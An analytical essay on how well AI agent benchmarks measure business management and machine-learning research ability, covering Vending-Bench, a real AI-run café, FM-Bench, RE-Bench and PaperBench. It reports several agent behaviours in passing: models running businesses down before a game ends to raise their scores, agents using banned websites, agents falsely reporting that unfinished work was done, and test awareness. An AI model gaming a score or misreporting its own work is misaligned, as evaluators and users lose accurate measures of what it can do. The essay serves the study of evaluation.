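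Mona's most expensive mistake may have been to stop ordering any fresh food in an attempt to save money. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese report from November, says that Mona did this in the summer after noticing pastries going to waste. Lunchtime customers found almost nothing to eat and left, some vowing never to return. In the original Vending-Bench, an empty machine loses that day's sales but doesn't affect demand the next day, so an agent could never lose customers for good. The café still wasn't profitable in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days, with the cost of running the model often matching or exceeding the day's revenue.

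### Which claim the evidence supports

A good score on Vending-Bench 2 is direct evidence that a model can run a small simulated business at a profit, though the leading models remain far below the estimate for a good human strategy. This evidence is specific to the harness and settings that Andon Labs used, as the results for Opus 4.8 show.

The evidence from real vending machines is encouraging but limited. Petersson says the machines barely worked at first, worked reasonably well about six months later and eventually became too easy. Scores in the simulation rose over roughly the same period. But models were improving at nearly everything, so the two trends don't show that success in the simulation predicts success with real machines. A better test would give several models similar machines and rotate the models between offices, so that none always had the easiest customers. If the models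 that earned most in the simulation also earned most in the offices, that would be stronger evidence of predictive validity.

The evidence counts against relying on the simulation score to judge whether a model can run a larger real business. GPT-5.5 came third in the simulation and has so far failed to make the café profitable. This is one model in one café, and no human manager has run the same café for comparison. A person might lose money there too, since many new businesses do. But some mistakes, such as no longer selling food because some of it went to waste, would harm almost any café, whatever its location.

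Andon Labs can't open a hundred identical cafés to see how often a model makes that mistake. Petersson proposes copying a real business at a chosen moment, with the agent's whole history, and continuing from there in simulation. He says this also makes models less likely to notice that they are in a test. Andon Labs tried it with one of the radio stations its agents run, testing each model 25 times on a listener's request for a song associated with Nazi marches. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. The same method could show how often each model would cancel the café's pastries, but not reliably how cancelling them affects profits, because the customers after the copy are simulated.

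This evidence falls far short of showing that an agent can manage resources in general. Andon Labs' own businesses show that an agent can earn money without using it well. One radio agent sold an advertising slot for $250, but Petersson says the stations spend money as soon as they get it, often on new songs, and rarely seem to plan ahead. The shop game tests long-term investment very little and does not test managing staff.

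A low score also wouldn't show that a model can't acquire capital, because the model could try methods that don't require keeping a vending machine stocked, such as fraud or selling software online.

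## What other management games measure

Winning at chess is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, though people long thought the game required it. A good player has to plan ahead, judge positions that are too complicated to calculate, and respond to an opponent. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It searched enormous numbers of positions and scored them with rules that its designers had tuned for chess.

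As chess suggests, evaluators can test any proxy game by writing a short script or a narrow solver for it and seeing how well it scores. If it scores well, the game doesn't require the target capability. A low score is less informative, because somebody else might write a better script. A high score also doesn't show that the models used a shortcut, since a model could reach the same score through good judgement, so evaluators need other evidence to tell which it did.

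### Scripts that beat the models

In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had 16 models run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. They wanted to test several skills together, including adapting to a changing world, so customers' preferences drift, competitors improve and the economy rises and falls. They also wrote a script that never changes its prices, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts its computing capacity to recent usage.

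The script finished with $15.76 million. The best model run, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, finished with $12.63 million, and only two other models ended any run with more money than they started with. So a company can do better than every model tested while hardly adapting.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. Chen and colleagues tried many settings for the script and reported the best result, whereas a model had to find a profitable strategy during the run. They also roughly estimate that a company could make $2.2 billion. Scoring far above the script may well require adaptation, but no model has come close to doing so.

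*AutoVend*, in which an agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 days, includes a fairer script. The script follows textbook stock-control rules and uses only data available to the models. It finished with about 211,000 yuan, more than four of the five models averaged. The fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged about 309,000 and beat the script in all three runs, so these rules can't explain its score. However, the model kept its machines 89% full on average, compared with 65% for the script. Fuller machines attract more customers in this simulation, and the designers chose the strength of that effect, so part of the model's lead may depend on their choice.

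*AutoVend* also compares its simulated customers with real ones. Over an eight-week test period on 67 real machines, simulated sales came within 0.7% of the actual total. The paper assumes how customers respond to prices and doesn't test that assumption. The game is therefore better evidence about choosing and ordering stock than about pricing it.

### Building factories by writing code

Factorio is a commercial computer game in which players mine raw materials and build chains of machines that turn them into increasingly complex goods. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) adapts the game to test how well language models plan and manage resources. The model writes Python programs that find materials, place machines and connect them, then reads the text and error messages that come back instead of seeing the screen.

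There are two settings. In *lab-play*, the model builds production lines for 24 different items. The easiest needs at most two machines and the hardest nearly 100. The model has 128 steps and succeeds if its factory reaches a target output, usually 16 items a minute. In *open-play*, it has 5,000 steps to build the largest factory it can, and its score is based on the value of everything it produces.

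Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the six models in both settings. It succeeded in 21.9% of its lab-play attempts, while GPT-4o mini succeeded in 5.2%. In open-play, its median score was about 293,000, compared with 55,000 for Llama 3.3 70B. These are old models, so the results are now more useful for understanding the test than for judging what AI can do.

Lab-play hardly tests resource management, because the model starts with all the parts and technologies it needs and never has to choose what to go without. Open-play does involve such choices. Research uses up materials now and increases production later, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested in it consistently. After about 3,000 steps it began using better drills, and its score rose from 200,000 to 300,000. A model can evidently carry out a plan and still be poor at choosing one. Gemini 2 could build simple automated factories in lab-play,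 but in open-play it once spent about 100 steps making over 300 wooden chests by hand.

In both settings, a model can also plan its resources well but still get a low score because it puts a machine in the wrong place. Models often placed machines on top of each other or left no room to connect them. Hopkins and colleagues note that one misaligned machine can stop a whole factory.

Programming skill also matters. Hopkins and colleagues found that models that were better at programming got higher scores. GPT-4o once misused the same command for 78 steps in a row, getting the same error message each time. Errors in the code itself, such as using a variable that didn't exist, caused 46% of Gemini 2's program failures, compared with 3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

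Programming and spatial reasoning are relevant to a test of running factories through code, but they are irrelevant influences on the scores when the test is used to support a claim about managing resources. Evaluators could measure how much these skills matter by giving each model a command that places a complete, working block of machines. If the ranking of the models changed a lot, the original scores mostly reflected layout and coding.

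### Twenty years of running a football club

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts a model in charge of a football club for 20 simulated years. All 16 clubs in the league pick their first squads on the same budget. The model then trades players, negotiates contracts, invests in facilities and youth, and chooses the team. The game stops for decisions 340 to 400 times. Each stop begins a new conversation, so the model can carry plans forward only by writing them in a notebook.

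Wang and colleagues define management by four demands, and they built each one into the game:

- Important information stays hidden. Nobody can see a player's true ability, and each scout's estimates have a permanent bias.
- Consequences build up over years. Young players take a long time to develop, and a club that runs out of money may have to sell players.
- The environment adapts to what the manager does. For example, a club's secret asking price for a player rises each time it rejects a bid.
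- The manager has several goals at once, because the board judges both results and finances and can fire the manager.

The final score combines honours, growth in the club's value and the value of the squad. Each has diminishing returns, so a first league title adds 17.7 points and a second adds 8.7. In the solo game, each model played against 15 scripted clubs in three worlds, with the random details of each world fixed by a number called a *seed*. The table shows the best and worst of the 15 models, with some players for comparison.

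| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Script that can see hidden information | 95.54 |
| Claude Fable 5 (best model) | 90.94 |
| Best human (one run) | 74.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (worst model) | 36.90 |
| Script following sensible rules | 17.05 |
| Script that does nothing | −0.90 |
| Script that acts at random | −17.21 |

The sensible script limits wages to 60% of revenue, sells players over 32 and rests tired ones. It scored well below every model, so these rules aren't enough to do well. A search over many scripts, like the one Chen and colleagues ran, might find much better rules. Twenty simulated years take 76 seconds on one processor core, so trying a thousand scripts would take only about 21 hours.

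The script that scored 95.54 uses the same tools as the models, but it is also given each player's true ability and the lowest price each seller will accept. With this hidden information, fixed rules are enough to beat every model. The score gap between the two scripts doesn't isolate the effect of this information, because the script that has it also has better rules, including a routine for avoiding dismissal.

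Claude Fable 5 came close to the informed script without learning the market's prices. The informed script completes every purchase with its first offer, while the median model needed 30 offers and Fable 5 needed nine. Fable 5 limited the problem by trading very little, making only about one offer every two years. Hidden information still affected its other decisions, such as whom to pick for the team, but a model could evidently get the top score without being good at judging prices.

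Six people who had never played the game also tried it. Four were permanently fired between the eighth and thirteenth years, and none of them scored above 6. The other two scored 74.64 and 59.95, and the higher score was about level with that of the 13th of the 15 models. These results can't show how well a skilled human would do, because all six people were beginners and they played in only one world.

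Some differences between the models depend on the scoring rules. Models that held less idle cash tended to score higher, but the game counts cash above three times the annual wage bill at only 30% of its value, so the scoring itself penalizes large reserves. The original Vending-Bench counted hoarded stock at its full cost. Neither rule shows how large a reserve a real business should keep.

As in Vending-Bench 2, models benefit from winding down before the game ends, and those that cut investment in facilities and youth in the last few years tended to score higher. This problem is more extreme in CEO-Bench because it counts only final cash. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 of its best run, yet that run finished with $11.3 million, the second-best result of any model.

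### A shorter game and a game with live rivals

A five-year game would be cheaper, but it might rank the models differently. Wang and colleagues compared the standings at different times using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. On one seed, the correlation with the final ranking was only 0.19 after five years and 0.78 after 15. DeepSeek V4 Pro was first after both five and ten years but finished 12th, while Grok 4.5 was 13th after five years and finished third.

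Some of this could be noise, since ten of the 15 models were within five points of each other at year 5. The models were also playing a 20-year game. One that spent heavily on young players might have looked weak at year 5, but it might have played differently and done well in a game that ended then. Only running a five-year game could show how the models would rank in it. But evaluators clearly can't stop the long game early and treat the standings as a forecast. The early standings probably depend more on how well a model picked its first squad.

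Wang and colleagues also put all 15 models and the sensible script into one shared world, which they call the Arena. Their published scores allow a second check. For each model, let *d* be the difference between its rank in the solo game and its rank among the models in the Arena. The squares of these differences add up to 236, so the rank correlation is

1 − (6 × 236) / (15 × (15² − 1)) ≈ 0.58.

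Claude Fable 5 came first in both, but Kimi K2.6 fell from second to ninth and MiniMax M3 rose from 14th to seventh.

The scripted clubs in the solo game are a likely reason for the difference. On one seed, 13 of the 15 models were top of the league after ten years, so beating those clubs did little to separate the models by then. In the Arena, ten different models won the title, and the champion kept it in only two of 19 seasons. Fable 5 made 91 offers for players in the Arena and about nine in the solo game. The Arena seems to test how well a model competes with capable rivals, which the solo game mostly doesn't test.

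However, Wang and colleagues ran the Arena only once, in a world they hadn't used for the solo game, so luck and the change of world could also have moved models up or down. With only 15 models, the underlying correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.85. Kimi K2.6 is the best evidence that the rivals mattered, because its solo scores barely varied across three worlds. Running the solo game in the Arena's world, and the Arena in several worlds, would help separate these explanations.

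### Who decides what management involves?

This research is somewhat circular. Wang and colleagues define management as four demands, build a game around them, and conclude that the game measures whether models can manage. They don't compare anyone's score with how well that person has run a real organization. Real managers also have to persuade and motivate people, whereas negotiating for a player in FM-Bench means submitting a number and seeing whether the game accepts it.

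Wang and colleagues offer some evidence for their definition. They asked their six human players what had been difficult, without telling them about the four demands, and their answers covered all four. This suggests that the demands affect players as intended, but it doesn't show that real organizations are hard to run for the same reasons.

The best reply to the objection is that every measurement needs a definition, and this one is explicit enough to dispute. Someone who thinks motivating staff is essential can point out that the definition omits it. Wang and colleagues also built in settings that make each demand easier or harder, which lets evaluators check whether that demand affects scores. For example, evaluators could make the scouts more accurate and see which models improve.

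This reply is enough to support the claim that a high-scoring model can run a simulated organization with these four features. Supporting the broader claim about management would require comparing the scores with an independent measure of management ability. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their rankings carry over to other long tasks.

A simple first step would be to have experienced managers and beginners play the game. If the managers did no better, that would suggest the game doesn't measure management skill well. *Comparing Business Experts and Novices in Complex Problem Solving* uses this design with CHOCO-FINE, a simulated company that participants ran for about two hours. The researchers also asked business owners how realistic its market, competitors and other parts were.

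### A simulated shirt factory and real jobs

Psychologists have also compared people's scores in a management game with how well they do their jobs. In the Tailorshop, which researchers have used for decades, a player runs a small shirt business for 12 simulated months, deciding such things as how many workers to employ and how much to spend on advertising. Danner, Hagemann and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Performance in Dynamic Decision Making*, had 158 employees play it and compared their scores with supervisors' ratings of their work.

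Players were told to maximize the company's value. Danner and colleagues scored them both by the total change in value and by the number of months, from the second to the twelfth, in which it rose. The two scores correlated at only 0.13, so the people who increased the value most were often not the ones who increased it most regularly. Most AI management games report a final total, and a different score from the same runs might rank the models quite differently.

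Danner and colleagues estimated the *reliability* of the growth score, meaning the share of its variation that comes from consistent differences between people rather than chance. It was 0.70 for a single month. A standard formula then gives the reliability of all 11 months together:

(11 × 0.70) / (1 + 10 × 0.70) ≈ 0.96.

They couldn't estimate the reliability of the total change in the same way, because their statistical model didn't fit it. The table shows how both scores correlate with other measures.

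| Other measure | Months of growth | Total change in value |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' ratings | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Income | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| A simulated space flight | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Intelligence test | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The correlation between months of growth and supervisors' ratings rises from 0.19 to 0.22 when intelligence is held constant, so the game seems to measure something useful that the intelligence test misses. But a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the ratings. A game can measure something very consistently and still be a poor guide for an employer to how well somebody works. The corresponding correlation for total change could easily be due to chance.

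These results can't settle whether the Tailorshop measures management ability, because only 6% of the participants were managers or senior officials. The largest group, 40%, worked in services and sales, and a supervisor's opinion of a shop assistant is a poor measure of the ability to run a business. The profits of small-business owners would be a better measure.

The reliability of 0.96 describes agreement between months of a single run, and a bad early decision could hurt a player for many months. It doesn't show that the same person would do well in a second run. According to *Sometimes More is Too Much*, part of a later dispute about the game, critics worried that a single run may be unreliable, and after 30 years researchers still hadn't agreed on how to run or score the Tailorshop. In *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, each participant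 therefore ran two factories with different starting values and economic conditions.

Evaluators can easily test models in several simulated worlds by changing the seed. Neither CEO-Bench nor AutoVend did this, so their rankings might not hold in another world. FM-Bench used three seeds in the solo game, and four models' scores varied by more than 20 points across the seeds.

Evaluators can also replace one complicated game with several simple ones, which provide more data in the same time. A 2015 study by Greiff and colleagues claimed that such a set measured complex problem solving better than the Tailorshop. In *When Less Is Less*, researchers who had helped develop both kinds of test rejected that claim. They pointed out that other researchers had mostly checked the simple tasks against school grades, a narrow criterion for such a broad ability. In AI tests too, using many short tasks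 can make a score more reliable but leave out the long-term consequences that make management difficult.

### Do the games rank models alike?

If these games measured the same ability, models that did well in one would tend to do well in another. Eleven models played both CEO-Bench and the solo version of FM-Bench. Their ranks by best run in CEO-Bench and by average score in FM-Bench have a correlation of only about 0.18. Among the eleven, Claude Fable 5 was first in both games, but Claude Opus 4.8 was third in CEO-Bench and ninth in FM-Bench, while Kimi K2.6 was ninth in CEO-Bench and second in FM-Bench.

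This is weak evidence against a single ability to manage. Eight of the eleven models lost money or went bankrupt in CEO-Bench, so much of that ranking compares models that failed. Scores also depend on the harness. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse when Chen and colleagues replaced their own simple harness with the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

Even if two games did rank models similarly, the reason might be a narrower skill such as keeping good notes. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), 12 models ran a simulated startup for a year, and only three consistently ended with more than their starting capital. Wang and colleagues report that the best predictor of success in that game was how models used a scratchpad, and their own game also makes models depend on a notebook. Evaluators could test this explanation by giving every model the same well-kept records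 and seeing whether the rankings change.

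## Single machine-learning tasks as a test of research ability

Machine-learning research is easier to break into parts than management, because most projects go through similar steps. Imagine a researcher who suspects that a language model wastes training time on text it can already predict. The project would involve:

1. Choosing a question: can training skip the easy text?
2. Forming a hypothesis: skipping the easiest tenth will save time without making the model worse.
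3. Designing an experiment: how large a model to train, how many times, and what to compare it with.
4. Implementing it: writing code that finds and skips the easy text.
5. Running it: keeping the training going when something crashes, within the budget.
6. Interpreting the results: working out whether a small gain is real or luck.
7. Deciding what to do next: trying a larger model, changing the method or giving up.
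8. Convincing others: writing up the evidence so that colleagues can check it.

A model can be good at some of these steps and poor at others. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 75 requests from researchers' own sessions with AI agents, covering seven stages from surveying the literature to writing up. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, met every requirement on 66.2% of the tasks. Designing and running experiments were among the three hardest stages for all seven models. Kimi K3 came third at coding but last at writing, so a test of coding alone would have ranked the models differently. Even this benchmark doesn't test choosing a research question, because each task starts from a researcher's request.

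Single machine-learning tasks test fewer steps and supply the rest ready-made. The table compares four of them.

| Step | Anthropic's speedup test | RE-Bench | PaperBench | Speedrunning benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Forming a hypothesis | Tested | Tested | Supplied | Tested only without hints |
| Designing an experiment | Mostly supplied | Partly tested | Mostly supplied | Supplied |
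| Implementing it | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Running it | Tested on a small scale | Tested | Tested | Mostly supplied |
| Interpreting results | Mostly supplied | Mostly supplied | Partly tested | Mostly supplied |
| Deciding what to do next | Tested | Tested | Partly tested | Partly tested |
| Convincing others | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

### Speeding up a given program

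In Anthropic's speedup test, Claude has to guess which change to the training code might save time, make the change, time the result and decide what to try next. This tests more than coding, since the model repeats several steps of research without help. But Anthropic chooses the goal and the measure of success, and the model has little to interpret because the measured time shows whether a change worked.

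The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was. If a model cuts a program's running time from 520 seconds to 10, the speedup is 52 times. If the evaluators had first fixed an obvious flaw that halved the starting time, the same final program would count as a speedup of only 26 times. Anthropic therefore warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speedup. It considers comparisons between models on the same starting code more informative, such as the rise from about 3 times to about 52 times.

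Claude Mythos Preview's speedup of 52 times is 13 times what a skilled researcher reaches in four to eight hours, but this doesn't make the model 13 times as good as a researcher. A person might get much further in a month. The gap is also smaller when counted in halvings of the running time, since a speedup of 4 times takes two halvings and a speedup of 52 times takes nearly six.

### Engineering under a time budget

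RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, consists of seven open-ended engineering tasks that each take a person several hours. On most of them, the model can check its score as it works. In Optimise LLM Foundry, which resembles Anthropic's test, the model has to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model. In the Scaling Law Experiment, the model uses small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one, and it doesn't see its score.

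METR also had human experts attempt the tasks. When both had two hours, the best AI agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over separate attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The experts gained more from extra time. A comparison at two hours alone would have made the agents look like far better engineers.

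Google DeepMind uses five of the seven tasks in its safety tests, leaving out two that need internet access. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company gives the model 32 hours, split into 16 two-hour attempts, and usually counts the best one. The model therefore never has to work on one solution for more than two hours, which avoids the long stretches where the 2024 agents did worst.

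Google DeepMind reports scores relative to a human-written solution, which counts as 1. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the newer model averages 1.27, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On Optimise LLM Foundry, it cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution takes 94. The model card calls this double the human score, but there are other reasonable ways to compare the two:

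- By final speed, the model's program is 94 / 47 = 2 times as fast.
- By time saved, the model did (300 − 47) / (300 − 94) ≈ 1.2 times as well.
- By the number of times each solution halved the running time, the model did log(300 / 47) / log(300 / 94) ≈ 1.6 times as well.

An average such as 1.27 also depends on choices like this, so it doesn't mean the model is 27% better at research engineering than a person.

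Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below its alert threshold for machine-learning research. It argued in the earlier report that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what researchers do, so a model with low scores is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. This argument relies on models doing badly, so it was easier to make when they scored below the human solution. Now that the average score is above 1, the human solution's score, the company needs a reason to think that any model able to speed up research would score much higher.

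### Reproducing a paper, from instruction to score

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers supply the questions, the hypotheses and most of the experimental design. The agent has to work out the missing details, write all the code and run the experiments.

One of the papers, *What Will My Model Forget?*, is about forecasting which examples a language model will start to get wrong after its developers correct other mistakes. An attempt at this paper goes through five stages:

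1. The agent receives the paper, the authors' clarifications and the instructions. It may search the web but may not use the authors' code, and it can't see the marking scheme.
2. It works for up to 12 hours with one graphics processor (GPU), and must leave a script that runs all of its experiments.
3. The evaluators run the script on a clean machine, which helps them tell real results from numbers that the agent copied out of the paper.
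4. Another language model marks the work against a long list of requirements, each of which the agent either meets or fails.
5. A program combines the marks into a score, giving more weight to the more important requirements.

There are three kinds of requirements. For this paper, one requirement is that the agent has written code to generate a particular model's predictions. Another is that the code for testing a forecasting method has run and recorded its scores. A third is that these scores match the paper's finding that the forecasts get worse without a certain term.

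Suppose one part of a paper has one requirement of each kind, and the finding counts twice as much as each of the others. An agent that writes and runs the code but gets a different result scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 50% on this part. If the part makes up 60% of the paper, and the agent scores 20% on everything else, its final score is

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%.

An agent could therefore score 38% without reproducing any findings. A score of 100% means meeting every requirement, which is harder than matching a good researcher. Starace and colleagues don't expect even the original authors' code to score 100%, because such code is often incomplete or buggy.

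PaperBench recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning to find out what a good researcher would score. Three people tried to replicate each of four papers. On three of those papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

The people and the model had the same papers and clarifications, nearly the same instructions, similar computing power and the same banned websites, so these factors can't explain the gap. But the comparison favoured people in other ways. Participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about, and after a week only the best of the three attempts continued. Starace and colleagues compared this attempt with o1's average over three runs. Participants could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. o1 therefore did worse than a well-matched specialist with AI tools, a higher standard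 than an ordinary researcher working alone.

As in RE-Bench, the model led at first, but people later overtook it. o1 hardly improved after the first hour and fell behind after about a day.

In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, had the best score, 21.0%. Lin and colleagues cite a more recent score of 93.0%, which Qwen reported for its Qwen3.8-Max model on PaperBench Code-Dev. This version of the test is easier because the judge only reads the code and nobody runs it. With the same harness, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the 93.0% is weak evidence about whether Qwen's model could reproduce the papers' results.

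### Repeating improvements that people have already made

In the NanoGPT speedrun, an online community competes to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between June 2024 and May 2025, it cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of these improvements into tasks. An agent starts with the code for one record and tries to match the next. Its score is

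(old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record).

If the old record is 600 seconds, the next record is 500 and the agent reaches 560, the agent has recovered 40 of the 100 seconds, or 40% of the human improvement. An agent that makes the program slower gets a negative score. The comparison doesn't control for time or information, since the human record-setters had no fixed time limit but also no hints about the answer.

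The agent gets up to three hints describing the improvement: pseudocode (an outline of the program in simplified code), a summary in words, and a short paper. Comparing results with and without hints helps separate the ability to come up with an idea from the ability to implement it. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the improvement on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% with pseudocode and 46% with all three hints. If it had lacked only the ideas, the hints should have brought it close to 100%, so implementation must also have been a major obstacle. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with one hint than with none, probably because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs.

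Zhao and colleagues also had o3-mini build on its own code instead of starting each task from a human record. The model recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. This weakness doesn't show up in the standard tasks because the agent gets a fresh, working program each time, whereas researchers on a real project usually have to deal with the effects of their earlier mistakes.

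### When the answer is already public

A model that has read about an improvement can repeat it without working it out. The community has published the code and an explanation for every speedrunning record. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen these in training, but the models they tested did too badly for memory to have helped much. Without hints, many agents left the code almost unchanged.

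A high score from a newer model would be harder to interpret, because the model might have either remembered the improvement or rediscovered it. Zhao and colleagues measured how closely each agent's code resembled the human solution, and evaluators could use the same measure to check for recall. A fast program that works differently from the human one would suggest the model found its own solution. A close match would be less conclusive, since there may be only one natural way to make the improvement.

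PaperBench bans agents from using the original code for the papers they replicate, and a monitor searches the agents' logs for banned websites. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 runs this way, but the monitor cannot detect what a model remembers from training. They thought recall probably didn't affect the models of early 2025, because the papers were so recent. That assumption is no longer safe for newer models such as Qwen3.8-Max, whose high score may also be partly due to recall.

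Recall could affect Anthropic's test even if nobody outside the company has seen the starting code. The NanoGPT records document methods that together made training a small model more than 15 times as fast. A model that learned these methods could try them on any similar program.

Recalling published methods is part of the ability to make ordinary training code faster, and human researchers use such methods too. But recall distorts the score when a task is meant to show that a model can discover new methods. Evaluators can test for discovery with improvements that people made after the model's training ended or that they never published.

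Models may also be worse at using new information than information from their training. One speedrunning record relied on FlexAttention, a software module released in August 2024, possibly too late for o3-mini and R1 to have learned about it. When Zhao and colleagues gave both models an explanation of the module with examples, o3-mini's score on that task fell from 10% to 6% and R1's fell from 9% to 7%.

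### When a program can judge the result

*ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on longer research projects, includes only projects whose success a program can measure because, according to the paper, judging other research is subjective and often needs experts, which is difficult on a large scale. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it favours problems where somebody has already decided what a good result looks like.

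Agents can do much worse when they have to assess their own work. In PaperBench, where agents don't see their marks, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, reporting that it had finished or hit a problem it couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues then tried a harness that prevented agents from stopping early and prompted them to work in small steps. o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, though Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. o1 could evidently do more than it had at first, but hadn't detected that its work was incomplete.

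An automatic check can also miss a serious mistake. In one of Lin and colleagues' tasks, agents had to repair a broken training program. Two attempts got it running again, and a check for successful training alone would have passed both. But one had changed how the program handled coordinates and calculated errors, so the program no longer followed the method in the paper it was based on. That attempt met 16 of the 20 requirements, while the other met them all.

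Anthropic's most ambitious example, published in April 2026, also had a numerical score. A team of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and they were scored on the share of a performance gap that they closed. The gap ran from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, and they proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves.

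This covers far more of research than speeding up a program does. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic offers. The score didn't show this because it didn't measure performance on those models. A researcher would have to think to ask whether the result transfers, and decide whether that mattered more than closing the last few percent of the gap.

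Google DeepMind makes a useful adjustment for this problem in RE-Bench. When the agent can see its score, the company counts the best of 16 attempts, since the agent could have picked that one itself. In the Scaling Law Experiment, where the score is hidden, it uses the average, because counting the best attempt would credit the agent with a choice it didn't make.

### When experiments are cheap

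Researchers who train large models have to choose which experiments are worth running, because a single run may take weeks and use much of their computing budget. They also have to guess whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one. Small tasks require much less of this judgement. In the speedrunning benchmark, an agent can make many attempts to improve the program, each taking at most an hour.

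Zhao and colleagues compared agents that wrote many separate versions of the program with agents that built on their earlier results. With any single hint, the separate attempts generally did about as well or better. With all three hints, o3-mini recovered 24% of the improvement through separate attempts and 46% with the best method of building on earlier results. So the benchmark can reward learning from experiments, but often starting over worked just as well.

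Small experiments can produce important findings. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun invented Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, and researchers later found that it also helps with much larger models. An AI model that made a similar discovery in a small task would have done real research, though somebody would still need to recognize that the method was worth trying at a larger scale.

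Evaluators could test whether an agent can tell from small experiments which method will work best on a larger model. They could allow it five small experiments, ask it to choose one method, and score that method on a larger model, which would avoid paying for many large runs. The Scaling Law Experiment is similar, in that the agent makes a prediction about a model larger than those it can train.

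### Why evaluators still use single tasks

The main advantage of a single task is that evaluators can repeat it under the same conditions. Anthropic can use its speedup test, for example, to compare models released a year apart on the same code. Research projects differ too much to compare this way, and few people would agree to repeat the same project for each new model.

Single tasks are also cheap compared with real projects. In 2025, running o1 on one PaperBench paper cost about $400, and marking the result cost about $66. An expert would have needed tens of hours to mark it. People can also attempt the same tasks under similar conditions, as they did for PaperBench and RE-Bench, so a model's scores can be compared with human scores. Most measures of a laboratory's progress don't allow that comparison.

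Failure on a single task can be especially informative because the task supplies much of what a researcher would otherwise have to come up with. o3-mini recovered less than half of an improvement even when given a detailed description of it, so the failure couldn't have come from a poor choice of question or a lack of ideas. Zhao and colleagues call the skills they test "necessary but not sufficient" for a reliable research agent. The harness can still cause a failure, as o1's results on PaperBench show, but evaluators can change it and try again within days.

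Success on these tasks can also be stronger evidence of research ability than their narrowness suggests. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, while major new ideas arrive years apart. If that's right, a model that excels at this cycle could do a large share of AI research even if people chose all the questions.

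However, this argument holds only if a model that can improve a small program can also handle the messier parts of the cycle, such as noticing a fault that doesn't show up in any score. AI abilities may be too uneven for one to imply the other. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading systems do well at some difficult tasks but struggle to recover from basic errors in longer work.

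Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions is a reason for caution about inferring research ability from a single task. When the researcher had gone off on a detour, the judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Neither set is a fair sample of research decisions, but together they don't suggest that Claude leads people in these decisions by as much as it does in speeding up code.

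Now that models beat people on many of these tasks, evaluators can learn more by removing some of the help the tasks provide. For example, they could limit the number of times a model can run the code, hide the timing results until the end, or give the model a whole research project and ask it to find the program most worth speeding up. Making one of these changes at a time would show which steps the model can do on its own.

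## Whether success on these tasks carries over to real research

People who expect faster research because a model scores well on a machine-learning task are relying on an argument like this:

1. Research needs the skills that the task tests.
2. A shortage of those skills is what holds research back.
3. Models that show the skills on small tasks with an automatic score keep them on large, unclear problems without one.
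4. So models with high scores will speed up research, or automate it.

Success on these tasks might be taken to show that a model can speed up research or that it can automate it. A model can speed up research by saving people time on some of the work, but to automate research it has to do everything, including the steps that are already done for it in a single task. Evidence that a model can't automate research may therefore not count against the claim that it can speed research up.

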